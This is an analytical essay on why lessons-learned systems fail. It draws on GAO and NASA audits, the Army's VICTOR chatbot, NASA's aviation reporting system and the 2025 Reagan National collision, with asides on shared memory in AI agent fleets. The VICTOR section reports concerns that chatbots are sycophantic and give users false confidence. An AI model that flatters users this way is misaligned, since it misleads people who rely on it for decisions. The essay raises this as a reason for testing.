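GAO publishes the status of each recommendation and the agency responsible for it, so readers can check whether the department followed up. GAO lists five recommendations, all now marked as implemented. The Joint Staff created a label and a shared section in the database in late 2015. The services issued instructions between 2016 and 2018. In 2017 the department decided against creating a new lead organization and made the Joint Staff's logistics directorate the focal point. The training requirement took longest. In their January 2025 note on it, the auditors cited an instruction that the department had updated two months earlier.

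This tracking is much tighter than what most of the services had in 1995, but it mostly shows that the department has issued documents. GAO's description of the department as "better positioned" to collect and share lessons is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that contracting mistakes have become rarer. Even auditors who had stressed testing in 1995 closed most items on the basis of documents, because an auditor can check in an afternoon whether an instruction exists, while finding out whether contracting has improved may take years and another war.

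HSToday's *GAO: DoD Should Share F35 Operational Lessons Across Military Services* summarizes a 2018 finding by auditors that the Marine Corps recorded its lessons about the F-35 fighter on its own website and relied on personal relationships, such as calls to colleagues in the Air Force or the Navy, to pass them on. The Joint Lessons Learned Program had existed since 2000, but no formal channel carried these lessons from one service to another. People had recorded the lessons and wanted to share them, so the failure was in distribution rather than follow-up.

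A phone call has advantages over a database because the person at the other end can answer questions and knows who is asking. But phone calls only connect people who already know each other, and GAO had already pointed out in 1995 that informal arrangements stop working when the military reassigns its staff.

Tom Dyson and John Tull, researchers at British universities, found much the same pattern between 2021 and 2025 when they compared the armies of Estonia, the Netherlands and Ukraine using 71 interviews. According to a University of Greenwich summary, informal learning dominates in these armies but remains fragile, while the formal processes lack visibility and trust. The researchers found that the main problem is turning lessons into practice, which fits the idea that these systems fail after lessons are stored. They also found that political constraints affect which lessons receive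 action. If so, a lesson's owner needs political backing as well as a deadline. They recommend structured handovers between people and making learning count in soldiers' careers, and the Portuguese Army has begun to apply their advice. Interviews show what soldiers believe goes wrong, but they can't show how often each cause is to blame.

### Who is able to act on the lesson?

Whether a lessons-learned system fails before or after it stores a lesson depends a good deal on who can act on that lesson. One Air Force wing had learned to leave more time between tanker aircraft at takeoff, so that the first could abort without forcing the second to abort too. Another wing could adopt this the same day. The organization mainly has to collect such lessons and get them to the right people, and it has often failed to do so. By contrast, thousands of people can know that communications systems are incompatible,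 but most of them can only work around the problem. The worst repeated failures of 1995 were largely of this second kind, and the ownership explanation is convincing for them.

An AI fleet will meet both kinds of lesson. Suppose a payment tool leaves out the tax. One instance writes "add the tax by hand" to shared memory, and every later instance does so. Employees would probably complain about the extra work, and somebody might eventually repair the tool, but instances may apply the workaround indefinitely. The better the shared memory works, the less anybody notices the fault. The operator therefore needs a way to report heavily used workarounds to someone who can fix the cause. The software can at least log how often instances retrieve each lesson, whereas the Army's schools could not tell the auditors what their lessons had changed.

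### New tools and a new owner

The Army has changed its tools and its organization since then. The Center for Army Lessons Learned ran Quick-Fire, a process that takes observations from receipt to finished lessons, which the Army's specialist centers write. *Transforming Lessons Learned* (Hillner, 2024, with later updates) explains that by mid-2025 the Army used generative AI to answer questions in ordinary language, link the answers to documents and search video. The AI could also draft after-action reports, which saves time but doesn't replace the review itself.

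The plans for 2026 included reports and video from the combat training centers, and software to find patterns and recommend solutions. These should help with collection, analysis and search. But the process, as Hillner describes it, ends with the delivery of a finished lesson, which at that point has been identified but not yet learned.

The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *CALL Insider newsletter, 1st QTR, FY26* (2026) still listed Quick-Fire in February. By July the Army had inactivated the Center and moved many of its staff and functions into a new Transformation Integration Directorate. Paul Reese, its acting director at the time, said the Army now had "the complete life cycle of observation, change and assessment under one organization" (Woode, 2026, *Combined Arms Command establishes Transformation Integration Directorate*). The directorate is supposed to find out what needs to change,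 see the change through and measure whether it solved the problem. It reports to a three-star general whose command can decide questions of doctrine, training and organization.

This is the most direct response yet to the auditors' 1995 complaint. It is too new to judge, and Reese said the full results might take a year or two to appear. Woode reports that one of the first signs of success will be how much faster the directorate can recommend changes. Speed matters in war, but this indicator covers only the stage the Army was already good at. A better indicator would be the share of recurring problems that stop, counted the way the Army once counted friendly fire.

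### Does VICTOR do more than find lessons?

VICTOR, the Army's new knowledge platform, combines a discussion forum with a chatbot. HSToday's *U.S. Army Creates AI Chatbot to Support Frontline Decisions* reported in April 2026 that VICTOR drew on more than 500 military data repositories and linked its answers to relevant posts and comments. By August the Army had identified over 1,600 databases to feed into it.

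The Army presents VICTOR mainly as a way to make lessons easier to find. The U.S. Army Combined Arms Command's *US Army Combined Arms Command advances AI-powered knowledge platform, VICTOR* (2026) describes soldiers wasting time searching disconnected databases for lessons. VICTOR is meant to give them instant answers on a phone. The first group of soldiers and civilians began testing it the month of the announcement, and the Army aimed to launch it more widely in the fall. The announcement does not mention assigning problems to anyone or checking fixes.

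Retrieval is worth improving. When Fritz was preparing for Iraq in 2007, he called the Center for Army Lessons Learned without knowing where his brigade would go or what to ask for. The Center sent him material on northern Iraq, but the brigade went to the area south of Baghdad. AFCEA's *Army Progressing on AI Systems for Modernization* (2026) reports that VICTOR is to update a soldier's profile after a move to another region and bring up tactics suited to that region, so it should do better. But better retrieval will not provide equipment that units lack, such as armored cars for supply units.

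One planned feature of VICTOR goes beyond retrieval. At a conference covered by AFCEA, Reese said the system would compare doctrine with observations and flag cases where a significant share of the force is not following doctrine. Such a gap could mean that soldiers need more training, or that the doctrine is wrong and they have found something better. People would then decide what to change. A team of 25 analysts could not analyze trends on this scale, and Reese's directorate is responsible for follow-up, so it could act on the flags. VICTOR may therefore help with ownership, but only if the directorate is required to answer each flag and later test what it did, an obligation the software can't create.

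Combining so many sources also carries a risk, because the databases hold doctrine, professional papers and observations from after-action reviews, which have not all been checked equally well. A soldier who opens a field manual knows that the Army endorses it. If a chatbot blends the manual with one platoon's guess, it may present both with equal confidence.

Critics have concentrated on another weakness, which is that chatbots tend to be sycophantic, or too ready to agree with the user. Semafor's *The US Army is developing its own chatbot* (2026), a short summary of a WIRED story, mentions experts who think this could be worrying in combat. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) cites two studies in support of a similar concern. Researchers at Princeton found that sycophantic chatbots give people false confidence, and researchers at Wharton found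 that users rely on a model's judgment even when they know it is wrong. Both studies are about language models in general, so they give a reason to test VICTOR but don't show that it has a fault.

The concern matters especially for lessons learned, because a lesson is often most useful when it contradicts the plan. The planning software of Aha and colleagues displayed matching lessons regardless of what the planner hoped to hear, but a chatbot's answer depends more on how the question is worded. A planner who asks why the northern road is the safest may get good reasons for taking it and not see a report in the database of mines on that road. The planner can check the answer by following the links to the original posts, but the Wharton result suggests that many users won't.

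## Why do lessons stored in a database go unused?

The Army is building VICTOR on the assumption that soldiers would use recorded lessons if they could find them. NASA's online database of lessons, which has run since the mid-1990s, is a good test of that assumption. Auditors asked NASA's project managers about the database in 2001 and again about ten years later. Most made little use of it. They complained about the search function, but many of those who searched found nothing that helped.

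### How a lesson entered the database

GAO's *NASA* (2002), an audit of how NASA learns from its missions, gives an example from the Landsat 7 satellite. Engineers tested the satellite's solar array early in development and found problems that could have delayed the program and raised its cost. The Goddard Space Flight Center recorded the lesson, which is to test devices that unfold in space as early as possible, and submitted it for NASA's Lessons Learned Information System, where other centers could find it.

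A lesson had to pass the three tests that the space agencies share before it entered the database: significance, validity and applicability. For the Landsat lesson, reviewers would ask whether late testing can harm a program, whether the account of the solar array was correct, and whether the lesson pointed to a specific design, process or decision. The center usually did the first review, and an office at headquarters did the last.

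The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012) describes a longer process that NASA set in 2005 for adding a lesson to the database. A committee at each center validated the lesson, with an expert's help if necessary, and wrote a recommendation. The center then cleared the text for export control, patents, legal problems and public affairs. After that, a manager at headquarters reviewed it and a curator uploaded it.

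None of the three tests checks whether the recommended change works, so an entry could be official and factually correct but still be only a lesson identified.

Nobody had to review old entries, either, and GAO found in 2002 that the system's 900 or so lessons stayed in it indefinitely without anyone checking whether they were still current or relevant. The advice about solar arrays may hold for decades, while advice about a particular computer chip may be useless in five years. Each reader had to work out which entries were still good. The office in charge counted visits and searches but didn't record how often projects applied a lesson.

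### What the managers told the auditors

GAO's *Survey of NASA's Lessons Learned Process* (2001) went to all 192 of the agency's program and project managers, and 60 percent gave usable answers. More than a quarter of these respondents had never heard of NASA's lessons-learned system. In the previous two years, 23 percent had submitted a lesson, 43 percent had not, and most of the rest didn't know. About 45 percent reported searching for lessons at least once in the same period, but only 17.5 percent had applied a lesson from the system, so most of the managers who searched used nothing they found.

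More than half of the managers said they found lessons useful less than 25 percent of the time. That rate would be acceptable if searches were quick, but one official told GAO that going through the database had taken about two weeks.

The second survey covered 28 of the 32 science and space flight projects that NASA launched between January 2005 and May 2011. Sixteen of the 28 project managers had used the system and 12 had contributed to it. These shares don't show that use had grown since 2001, even though they are higher, because they cover a whole project rather than two years. Only six of the 16 users called the system useful. The other ten said it had done nothing for their projects, and one manager commented that at least "we had checked this box".

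The NASA Office of Inspector General also compared the number of lessons centers submitted with the funding they received for the work. Between 2008 and 2010, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California contributed 35 lessons and received $70,000, or $2,000 per lesson. The Glenn Research Center in Ohio contributed five and received about $470,000, or about $94,000 per lesson.

The auditors note that Glenn's money also paid for knowledge sharing across the whole agency. JPL was one of two centers that added their own funds, so its true cost per lesson was higher. These facts make the contrast less damning, but even allowing for them, money doesn't explain which centers contribute.

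JPL submitted between 10 and 15 lessons every year, while most other centers contributed in bursts or hardly at all. Kennedy Space Center submitted 85 lessons in six years, but 78 of them arrived in 2010 and concerned the Space Shuttle. Compliance with the 2005 procedure doesn't explain the difference, since JPL and Glenn were the only two of the ten centers that fully complied. A more likely reason is that JPL had an internal lessons process that applied to all its projects, so its engineers were already writing lessons down.

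### Why managers didn't use the lessons

The easiest cause to see is that lessons are *hard to find*. In 2001 NASA's database covered so many topics that one manager complained of having to weed through irrelevant lessons to find a few "jewels". Contractors, who do much of NASA's work, had to apply individually for access. NASA later improved the search and put it on a new engineering website, but managers in the second survey still called the system hard to use. Either the improvements were too small or search was never the main obstacle.

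*Irrelevance* probably mattered more. Managers said that their projects were unique, or that the lessons came from projects "vastly different" from their own. Some of this must be true, because NASA builds many one-off machines. But people who think their project is unique will also see no point in telling others about it. One manager applied each satellite's lessons to the next in the series but entered none in the system, believing they would be useless elsewhere, so other projects could not judge the lessons for themselves.

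The age of the lessons also put people off, and a change in NASA's rules made this worse. Under its 2002 and 2005 rules, NASA asked for lessons throughout a project. In 2007, four years after the loss of the shuttle Columbia, it began asking for them only at the end. Space projects run for many years and often change managers, so a lesson from the design phase could be old or forgotten by then.

*Lack of time* affects both the reading and the writing of lessons. One manager described recording lessons as unfunded work on projects that were already short of money and time. Teams break up quickly after a mission launches, so few people remained to write lessons when the 2007 rules asked for them. The Chief Engineer saw the problem and, in a 2009 letter, urged teams to hold a workshop as soon as they finished a major piece of work, but later acknowledged that the letter had made no measurable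 difference.

Many managers also did not know that they had to contribute. Only 10 of the 28 knew of the requirement, although 11 of the 28 worked at JPL and were mainly concerned with its internal process. The database itself contains an entry that correctly identified the failure to submit lessons, NASA's *Lessons Learned Not Being Inputted Into Lessons Learned Information System (LLIS) Database* (2002), but the problem persisted ten years later.

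*Fear of looking incompetent* came up repeatedly in the first survey. Managers told GAO that someone who admitted a mistake might not be "deemed to be a good project manager". The public can read the database, which probably made the fear worse. Managers did not give fear as a reason in the second survey. It may have faded, or they may have been reluctant to tell an inspector general that they hide their mistakes.

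Irrelevant and outdated entries could be just as much of a problem in an AI fleet.

### How much does low use matter?

An organization may be learning even if few people use its database. NASA's managers said they got their lessons mainly from engineering reviews, project briefings and informal talks with colleagues. These let people ask questions, as the Marine Corps' phone calls about the F-35 did. When GAO asked managers which improvements they wanted, their first choice was more mentoring.

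Lessons shared informally tend to stay where they were learned. Managers knew a good deal about lessons from their own programs but much less about those from other centers, a gap the database was supposed to fill. Nobody is responsible for checking whether informally shared lessons are true, either.

The Mars Polar Lander shows what can happen when a lesson isn't applied. After its 1992 Mars Observer mission failed, NASA concluded that a spacecraft should send back data on its condition during critical events. The Polar Lander's designers left this out for the descent. NASA lost the $113 million lander in December 1999. Investigators concluded that its engines had probably shut down too early, because the software mistook signals from the unfolding legs for a landing. Data from the descent would not have saved the lander, but investigators could have used it to find out what went wrong.

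GAO presents this as a lesson that NASA failed to heed, but the designers may have known about it. GAO calls the omission a decision, and the Mars program was under heavy pressure to cut costs and save time, so the designers may have judged that following the lesson would take too much money or time. In that case, a better search engine would have changed nothing, but a binding standard might have helped because somebody would have had to ask for an exemption and give reasons.

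### What NASA did after 2012

The inspector general's auditors doubted that the system was worth the $782,000 it cost in 2011. The Chief Engineer agreed to review NASA's approach but called the spending a worthwhile investment, citing monthly usage figures.

This argument has some merit. Developing the Polar Lander cost about 145 times what the system cost in 2011, ignoring inflation, so a database that prevented one such loss in a century would pay for itself. But neither audit identified a loss that the system had prevented, and the budget doesn't include the weeks that managers spend searching. The same money might also do more good elsewhere. The NASA Office of Inspector General remained skeptical and kept its recommendation open.

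NASA then created the post of Chief Knowledge Officer. According to a later directive from NASA Ames Research Center, NASA also replaced its detailed 2005 procedure with a broader knowledge policy. *The Governance of Knowledge at NASA* (Hoffman, 2014), a conference paper, describes the new policy as federated rather than mandated from the top. By the time of NASA's *Advice for Building a KM Plan* (2018), every center and mission directorate had its own knowledge officer. The guide treats the database as one source among several, alongside case studies and facilitated group reviews. This approach suits the way managers had said they learned, but it seems less suited to getting lessons from one center to another, which had always been the weak point.

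NASA has kept the database despite these problems, and its *Lessons Learned* still calls it the agency's principal mechanism for collecting and sharing lessons from programs and projects. NASA's *Knowledge Management* (2025), a web page updated in June 2026, sets out the Chief Knowledge Officer's role, and maintaining the database is part of the work of NASA's knowledge staff. Users can now register their interests and be notified when a matching lesson appears. They can also contact the person who submitted a lesson, which restores some of the advantages of asking a colleague.

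It is unclear whether project managers use the system more than they did in 2012. NASA mentions thousands of visitors a month, but many may be students or members of the public, and visitor counts don't measure whether anyone applied a lesson. GAO pointed out the same gap in the agency's figures in 2002.

### Delivering a lesson at the moment of decision

A notice, like a mailed lesson, may arrive years before the engineer needs it. In the early 2000s NASA planned a redesign that would deliver key information to project members as they made critical decisions, but the strategy behind it never got past a draft. Aha and colleagues' planning software delivered lessons this way for evacuations. Weber and Aha (2003) report in *Intelligent delivery of military lessons learned* that this kind of delivery significantly improved how well plans performed.

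In the 2001 experiment by Aha and colleagues, simulated evacuations were shorter and fewer evacuees were hurt or killed when the software had lessons to offer. In each operation, troops gathered, traveled to the evacuees and took them to a safe place, using any of 81 routes and four means of transport. A simulated user built an 18-step plan by answering the software's questions and choosing how to break each task into smaller ones. There were 11 lessons, each offering a different way of doing one task, and the average plan used about three of them.

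Lessons also cut the average time until evacuees received medical help from 29 hours 37 minutes to 24 hours 13 minutes. Casualties among friendly forces fell from 9.41 to 6.57 percent, while enemy casualties hardly changed.

The statistics are weaker than the word "significantly" suggests. The team compared 100 pairs of plans using t, the average difference divided by its margin of random error, and got 1.60 for total duration and 1.39 for the time until medical help. To be significant at the 10 percent level, t has to reach about 1.66 in a two-sided test, which allows for lessons making the plans either better or worse. The results pass only with a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that lessons can't do harm. The team reported no such test for casualties.

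Another problem is that the team hand-picked the lessons used in the experiment. The Navy's database held about 56 lessons on evacuations, and the team chose 11 for their relevance and clarity, so people had already done the sorting that NASA's managers complained about. With the full database, the software might have interrupted planners with many poor matches, and real planners would soon have learned to dismiss them. The simulated user had no deadline and no reason to distrust the advice.

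The approach also takes a lot of work, as Aha and colleagues admit, because somebody has to rewrite each lesson so that software can compare its conditions with a plan. People then have to make the decision inside a software tool, whereas space project teams make many of their choices in meetings. Aha's team planned to test its method against ordinary keyword search with human subjects. Waisel, Regian and colleagues were still working on the problem in 2009, noting in *Just in Time Lessons Learned* that a soldier can recall only a few lessons at a critical moment.

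Good timing probably still helps, but the experiment says very little about how much it would help real planners.

### Writing the lesson into the standard

Suppose NASA's design standards required every project to test its unfolding parts by a certain milestone. The next team would then test its solar array early, even if it had never heard of Landsat 7 or had no time to read old lessons. Fear of blame should also matter less, since a standard doesn't have to name who made the mistake.

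NASA's 2005 procedure required centers to feed recommendations from lessons into their documents and training. Yet in 2012 six of the ten centers did not cross-reference lessons to their engineering standards, and five had no committee making sure that lessons reached the system for corrective action. These are probably the most serious failings the audit found, because they closed off the only way a lesson could help people who never opened the database.

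Few centers built lessons into their processes, perhaps because the work is expensive. One manager told GAO in 2001 that the real progress lay in "engineering the lessons into the processes", but that this was costly and hard. Somebody has to decide how general the rule should be, get the affected engineers to agree, and rewrite the document.

Standards are also better suited to lessons that apply widely, such as "Test unfolding parts early," which holds for nearly every spacecraft that has them. A lesson that holds only in rare circumstances would either clutter the standard with exceptions or force everyone to take a precaution that few need. Such lessons are better delivered inside a planning tool, because the software can first check whether they apply.

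| | Searchable database | Delivery inside a planning tool | Standard or checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user must do | Remember to look, then search and judge | Accept or reject a suggestion | Follow the rule or ask for an exemption |
| What someone must prepare | A readable entry | An entry whose conditions software can match | A rule that most of the affected engineers accept |
| Best suited to | Background reading and rare cases | Lessons that depend on circumstances | Lessons that nearly always apply |
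| If the lesson is wrong | Few people see it | Some planners may reject it | Everyone follows it until someone changes the rule |

The last row gives the main argument against putting lessons into standards quickly. A wrong lesson does little harm in a database that nobody reads, but in a standard it affects every project, including those whose engineers would have recognized the mistake. Cross-references help because an engineer who doubts a rule can look up the event behind it and judge whether the reason still applies.

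NASA's directives at least have expiration dates, a protection that its lessons lacked in 2002. Someone is supposed to review each directive before its date and renew, change or drop it. This works only if someone does the review. Several directives on NASA's list are past their expiration dates, including the knowledge policy, whose date was December 16, 2024.

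## What does aviation reporting do well, and why did it not prevent the 2025 Washington collision?

NASA's project managers mostly ignored its lessons database, but the agency also runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which receives around 10,000 reports a month from pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics. ASRS is the best-known system for getting people to admit mistakes, and railroads, hospitals and fire services have set up similar ones. Yet in January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided in Washington at a spot that controllers had already identified as dangerous.

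### A near miss that stayed inside one airline

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in cloud. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet too early. The aircraft hit a mountain, and all 92 people on board died. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), a crew from another airline had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and had narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

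The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting program in May 1975. Pilots had reason to be wary of reporting to the FAA because it can fine them and suspend their licenses. In April 1976, NASA, which knows a lot about aviation but cannot punish pilots, took over receiving and analyzing the reports. The FAA still helps pay for the system and grants the legal protection that encourages people to use it.

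### The path of one report

Suppose a pilot mistakes a closed stretch of pavement for a taxiway and reports it online. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read the report within five working days. The analysts, who are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, decide how urgent it is and whether it needs a full analysis. If several people have reported the same event, the analysts combine their accounts into one record. Similar events on different days remain separate, which makes this safer than the Navy's old practice of leaving out any lesson that resembled an existing one.

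When a report gets a full analysis, an analyst classifies the event in standard terms and may telephone the pilot to clarify details. Staff then remove everything that could identify the pilot. They return the top strip of the form, with the name and date stamp, as proof that the pilot submitted a report, and destroy the original. This keeps anyone from using the form to punish the pilot, but it also means that nobody can ask the pilot further questions.

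If the report describes a hazard, NASA sends an alert, without names, to an organization that can address it. In 2023 one alert concerned markings at the Los Angeles airport. An airport representative replied that the area met the standards but that its markings might be hard to make out in bad weather. An inspector checking only for compliance would have found nothing wrong. The representative said the airport would enlarge the painted X and move it closer to the runway edge.

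The edited report can also go into a public database, and the most instructive ones appear in *CALLBACK*, a monthly newsletter that typically gets more than 1.5 million reads a year. Alerts are much rarer. By April 2026 NASA had issued about 8,150 from 2.3 million reports, or roughly one for every 280. Between 2014 and 2023 the most common subject was the condition of airport facilities, which accounted for a quarter of the alerts. ASRS has no authority to correct anything itself, but problems like these usually have an owner who can fix them with something as simple as fresh paint.

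### Why people report

NASA describes the system as voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent, but the protection from punishment is limited. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still rule that the pilot broke the rules. It waives the fine or suspension only if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The pilot must also have sent the report within ten days of the violation or of becoming aware of it, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. A separate regulation bars the FAA from using the reports themselves to punish anyone, except where they concern accidents or crimes.

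The waiver lets careless pilots off to some extent, but it does not cover deliberate violations, and the FAA would never have heard of many of these mistakes without it. It also gives pilots a personal reason to report, because they get some protection in return. NASA's project managers did unpaid extra work when they submitted a lesson, and risked looking incompetent.

The arrangement seems to work, judging by the number of reports. ASRS received about 400 a month in its early days. NASA said in April 2026 that the system usually receives over 10,000 a month, although the February total was 8,846. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 4,695 of the February reports, and controllers sent 266.

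### What the reports cannot show

NASA warns users of its *ASRS Database Online* that it "does not verify or validate reports". Every entry is therefore an observation, in the terms used here, however carefully an analyst has classified it. The analysts can judge well whether an account is plausible, but they do not check radar tracks or interview the other crew.

Nor can anyone calculate from the database how often something goes wrong. The number of reports depends on three things:

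reports = flights × events per flight × share of events that people report

If reports of runway mistakes double, there may be twice as many mistakes, or a newsletter article may have prompted more people to report them. Total intake has grown about 25-fold since 1976, but flying has not become 25 times as dangerous. Intake fell by 39 percent in 2020, when the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet.

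The reports are also self-selected. The waiver gives pilots more reason to report when they may have broken a rule than when they were in danger but followed every rule, and someone who never noticed a near miss cannot report it. ASRS is therefore nearly useless for measuring problems, but it is useful for discovering them because a single credible report can show that a hazard exists. If one trained pilot has misread a chart, others can too.

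NASA credits the system with a large part in several changes, including the 1981 rule against unnecessary cockpit conversation during critical stages of a flight. It also admits that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

### How a finding becomes an obligation

For equipment problems, aviation has a much stronger tool than an alert, the airworthiness directive. The FAA can issue one when it finds an unsafe condition in an aircraft, engine or component and expects the same condition in others of that design. The directive is legally binding and specifies the affected products, the inspection or repair, and the deadline. The FAA normally publishes a proposal and takes comments first, but it can skip this in an emergency. Nobody may fly an affected aircraft that does not comply, though an owner can ask the FAA to accept another remedy that is equally safe. Most of the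 armed forces' lessons never had someone responsible for acting on them, a deadline and a penalty, as a directive does.

A binding lesson can still be inadequate. Nine days after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive. It required airlines to add instructions to the flight manual for cases in which a faulty sensor made the aircraft push its own nose down, but it left the automatic system that did this unchanged. In March 2019, the same system activated on a second 737 MAX, which crashed in Ethiopia. The two crashes killed 346 people.

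The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, has less power than the FAA. It determines the causes of accidents and issues recommendations. The law requires the Department of Transportation to answer these within 90 days, but it does not require the FAA to agree. The NTSB can keep a recommendation open for years, and it can publish a verdict on each answer, which pressures the agency through embarrassment. *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’* (Shepardson, 2026) explains that the board labels an answer "unacceptable" if an agency disagrees, proposes an alternative that would not solve the problem, or takes too long.

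### How much credit does the Commercial Aviation Safety Team deserve?

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) has relied since 1997 on agreement among the FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and unions. Its members study accident and incident data, estimate how much each possible measure would reduce risk, and adopt the most promising ones. The program's best-known claim is that the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008.

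The FAA attributes this fall to CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities", which is a big qualification. For example, one of the first measures CAST took up was equipment that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. The NTSB had recommended it after an American airliner hit a mountain in Colombia in 1995. A manufacturer had already developed it, and the FAA made it compulsory in 2000. Many airlines would have had it by 2008 even without CAST.

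Fatal airline accidents are also so rare that the figures vary a lot by chance. Suppose a country averages one every two years (an invented rate). Even if nothing improves, the chance of a four-year stretch without any is e⁻², or about 14 percent. CAST's period happens to end just before February 2009, when a commuter airliner crashed near Buffalo and killed 50 people.

Still, American passenger airlines then went almost 16 years without another major crash, and luck alone doesn't explain that well. CAST probably helped by getting companies to adopt measures before anyone forced them to. The 83 percent figure measures how much the risk fell, and there is no good way to work out how much of that fall was due to CAST.

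### The collision near Reagan National Airport

That run ended on the evening of January 29, 2025. American Airlines Flight 5342, a regional jet operated by PSA Airlines, was approaching Reagan National Airport when the controller asked the crew to switch to runway 33. An Army Black Hawk helicopter was flying down the Potomac on Route 4, a charted path that passed beneath the approach to that runway. The helicopter crew told the controller twice that they had the jet in sight and would keep clear of it, but they had probably not identified the right aircraft. The jet and the helicopter collided at about 278 feet, and all 67 people aboard them died.

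The helicopter was above the route's limit of 200 feet, but flying at the limit would not have provided much safety. NTSB's *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic* (2025), an urgent report issued six weeks after the accident, calculated that a helicopter at 200 feet over the east bank would pass about 75 feet below a jet on the normal glide path. Three Army pilots told investigators that they assumed the published altitudes kept them apart from airliners. Two of the four PSA pilots whom investigators interviewed had never heard of the helicopter routes.

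NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's failures first in its statement of probable cause. The FAA had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach, had not regularly reviewed the route or the available data, and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk. This failure to learn was one of several causes. The others included the air traffic system's overreliance on pilots seeing and avoiding each other, the workload of a controller who was handling airplanes and helicopters at once, and altimeter errors about which the Army had not properly informed its pilots.

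### What the FAA already had

Between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. In 85 of these events, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Airliners made 944,179 departures and arrivals in that period, so there was about one event for every 62 departures or arrivals, and one of the 85 closer events for every 11,100.

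FlightGlobal quoted NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy telling reporters that the figures came from a voluntary reporting system, but she seems to have misspoken. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, her later testimony to Congress, gives a rate of 390 such events a month and attributes it to ARIA, an FAA system that automatically measures distances between aircraft. That rate matches the 15,214 events over 39 months. The source matters because automatic data have none of the selection problems of ASRS.

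The testimony describes several other sources as well:

| Source | What it contained | Use before the collision |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | 85 reports of close calls with helicopters, February 2020 to October 2024 | PSA reviewed its own pilots' reports |
| ARIA | 390 close encounters a month | FAA staff reviewed the cases it flagged, mainly for broken rules |
| Radar tracks | 348 encounters within 500 feet on Routes 1 and 4, January 2018 to February 2025 | The FAA did not use them to count encounters |
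| Cockpit collision alarms picked up on the ground | About 15 orders to take evasive action a month within ten nautical miles, April 2023 to March 2025 | Nobody actively monitored them |

The pilots' 85 reports and the 85 serious events are different sets, and the numbers match by chance. Each year, pilots filed about 18 of these reports, while ARIA recorded nearly 4,700 encounters. Most of those encounters were not frightening, and many of the pilots could see each other, so one would not expect a report on each. But the voluntary reports gave little idea of how routinely helicopters and jets came close.

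ASRS had also collected warnings. A July 2015 report described a near miss between a helicopter and an airplane circling to land on runway 33, the same approach Flight 5342 would later make. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said in March 2025 that "the data was there."

### Which stage failed?

*Collection* mostly worked at the FAA and failed in the Army. Pilots in the helicopter's brigade had filed no hazard reports in the previous year, and the Army did not collect flight data that would have shown its helicopters exceeding the altitude limit. Investigators found that Army pilots felt free to raise concerns with their superiors, so fear doesn't seem to explain the lack of reports. Some FAA staff feared retaliation, and one safety specialist would speak to investigators only after retiring. Yet people filed 520 reports about the airport through the controllers' confidential program between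 January 2011 and August 2023. Two organizations are too few to prove much, but a well-used confidential channel seems to bring in more reports than a friendly atmosphere does.

*Verification* failed badly. ARIA flagged 874 cases around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025 for FAA staff to review, and the staff classified none as a near midair collision. According to Homendy, the reviewers focused on whether anyone had broken a rule. The rules allowed a helicopter pilot who reported a jet in sight to pass very close to it, so a dangerous encounter could break no rule. The reviewers also did not normally look up the voluntary reports on the same events.

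An AI fleet's logs would resemble ARIA's data, and a reviewer could make the same mistake with them. A reviewer who searches the logs only for instances that disobeyed their instructions will miss dangerous cases in which every instance obeyed.

*Distribution* was also weak. A helicopter without a collision alarm can set off a jet's alarm, and the FAA had no established process for telling the helicopter's crew. Helicopter operators were largely unaware of how often this happened. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures. Someone had to pass this lesson on, but it required no new rule or equipment.

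The decisive failure came later, when the FAA did not act on a lesson its own staff had already worked out. In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area. Controllers at the airport formed a working group, which proposed moving or abolishing the stretch of Route 4 beside the airport and repeated the recommendation in later years. Nothing came of it, and members recalled getting no explanation from higher management. The group also asked for warnings about "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused because its specification for such charts did not provide for them and it used the term for hazards on the ground.

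The controllers had identified the hazard and a workable remedy years before anyone counted 15,214 encounters. Anyone who compared the helicopter chart with the glide path could see the 75-foot gap, though better analysis would have strengthened the controllers' case. An FAA order required annual reviews of the helicopter routes, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had done one for Washington.

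In the FAA's defense, it had to watch thousands of places, while the investigators knew where to look. The FAA had no standard measure of a close encounter, so its staff could not easily tell whether 390 close encounters a month was unusual, and they may have taken years of near misses without a collision as proof of safety. Route 4 was also valuable to the police, the Coast Guard and the military.

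I find this persuasive about the data and much less so about the route.

Runway 33 took only about 4 percent of arrivals, so closing that stretch of Route 4 whenever the runway was in use would have caused helicopter operators little disruption. The FAA permanently closed the stretch within two months of the collision.

The structure of the FAA made the problem worse. The FAA can order an airline to change, but here the body that had to change was the FAA's own Air Traffic Organization, which runs the control towers. The office that has overseen that organization since 2004 is also part of the FAA. The NTSB is independent of the FAA but can't give it orders. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*, Homendy counted 17 times since 2006 that the board had recommended requiring ADS-B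 In, equipment that shows pilots the positions other aircraft broadcast. As late as November 2024, the FAA answered that its existing requirements were adequate.

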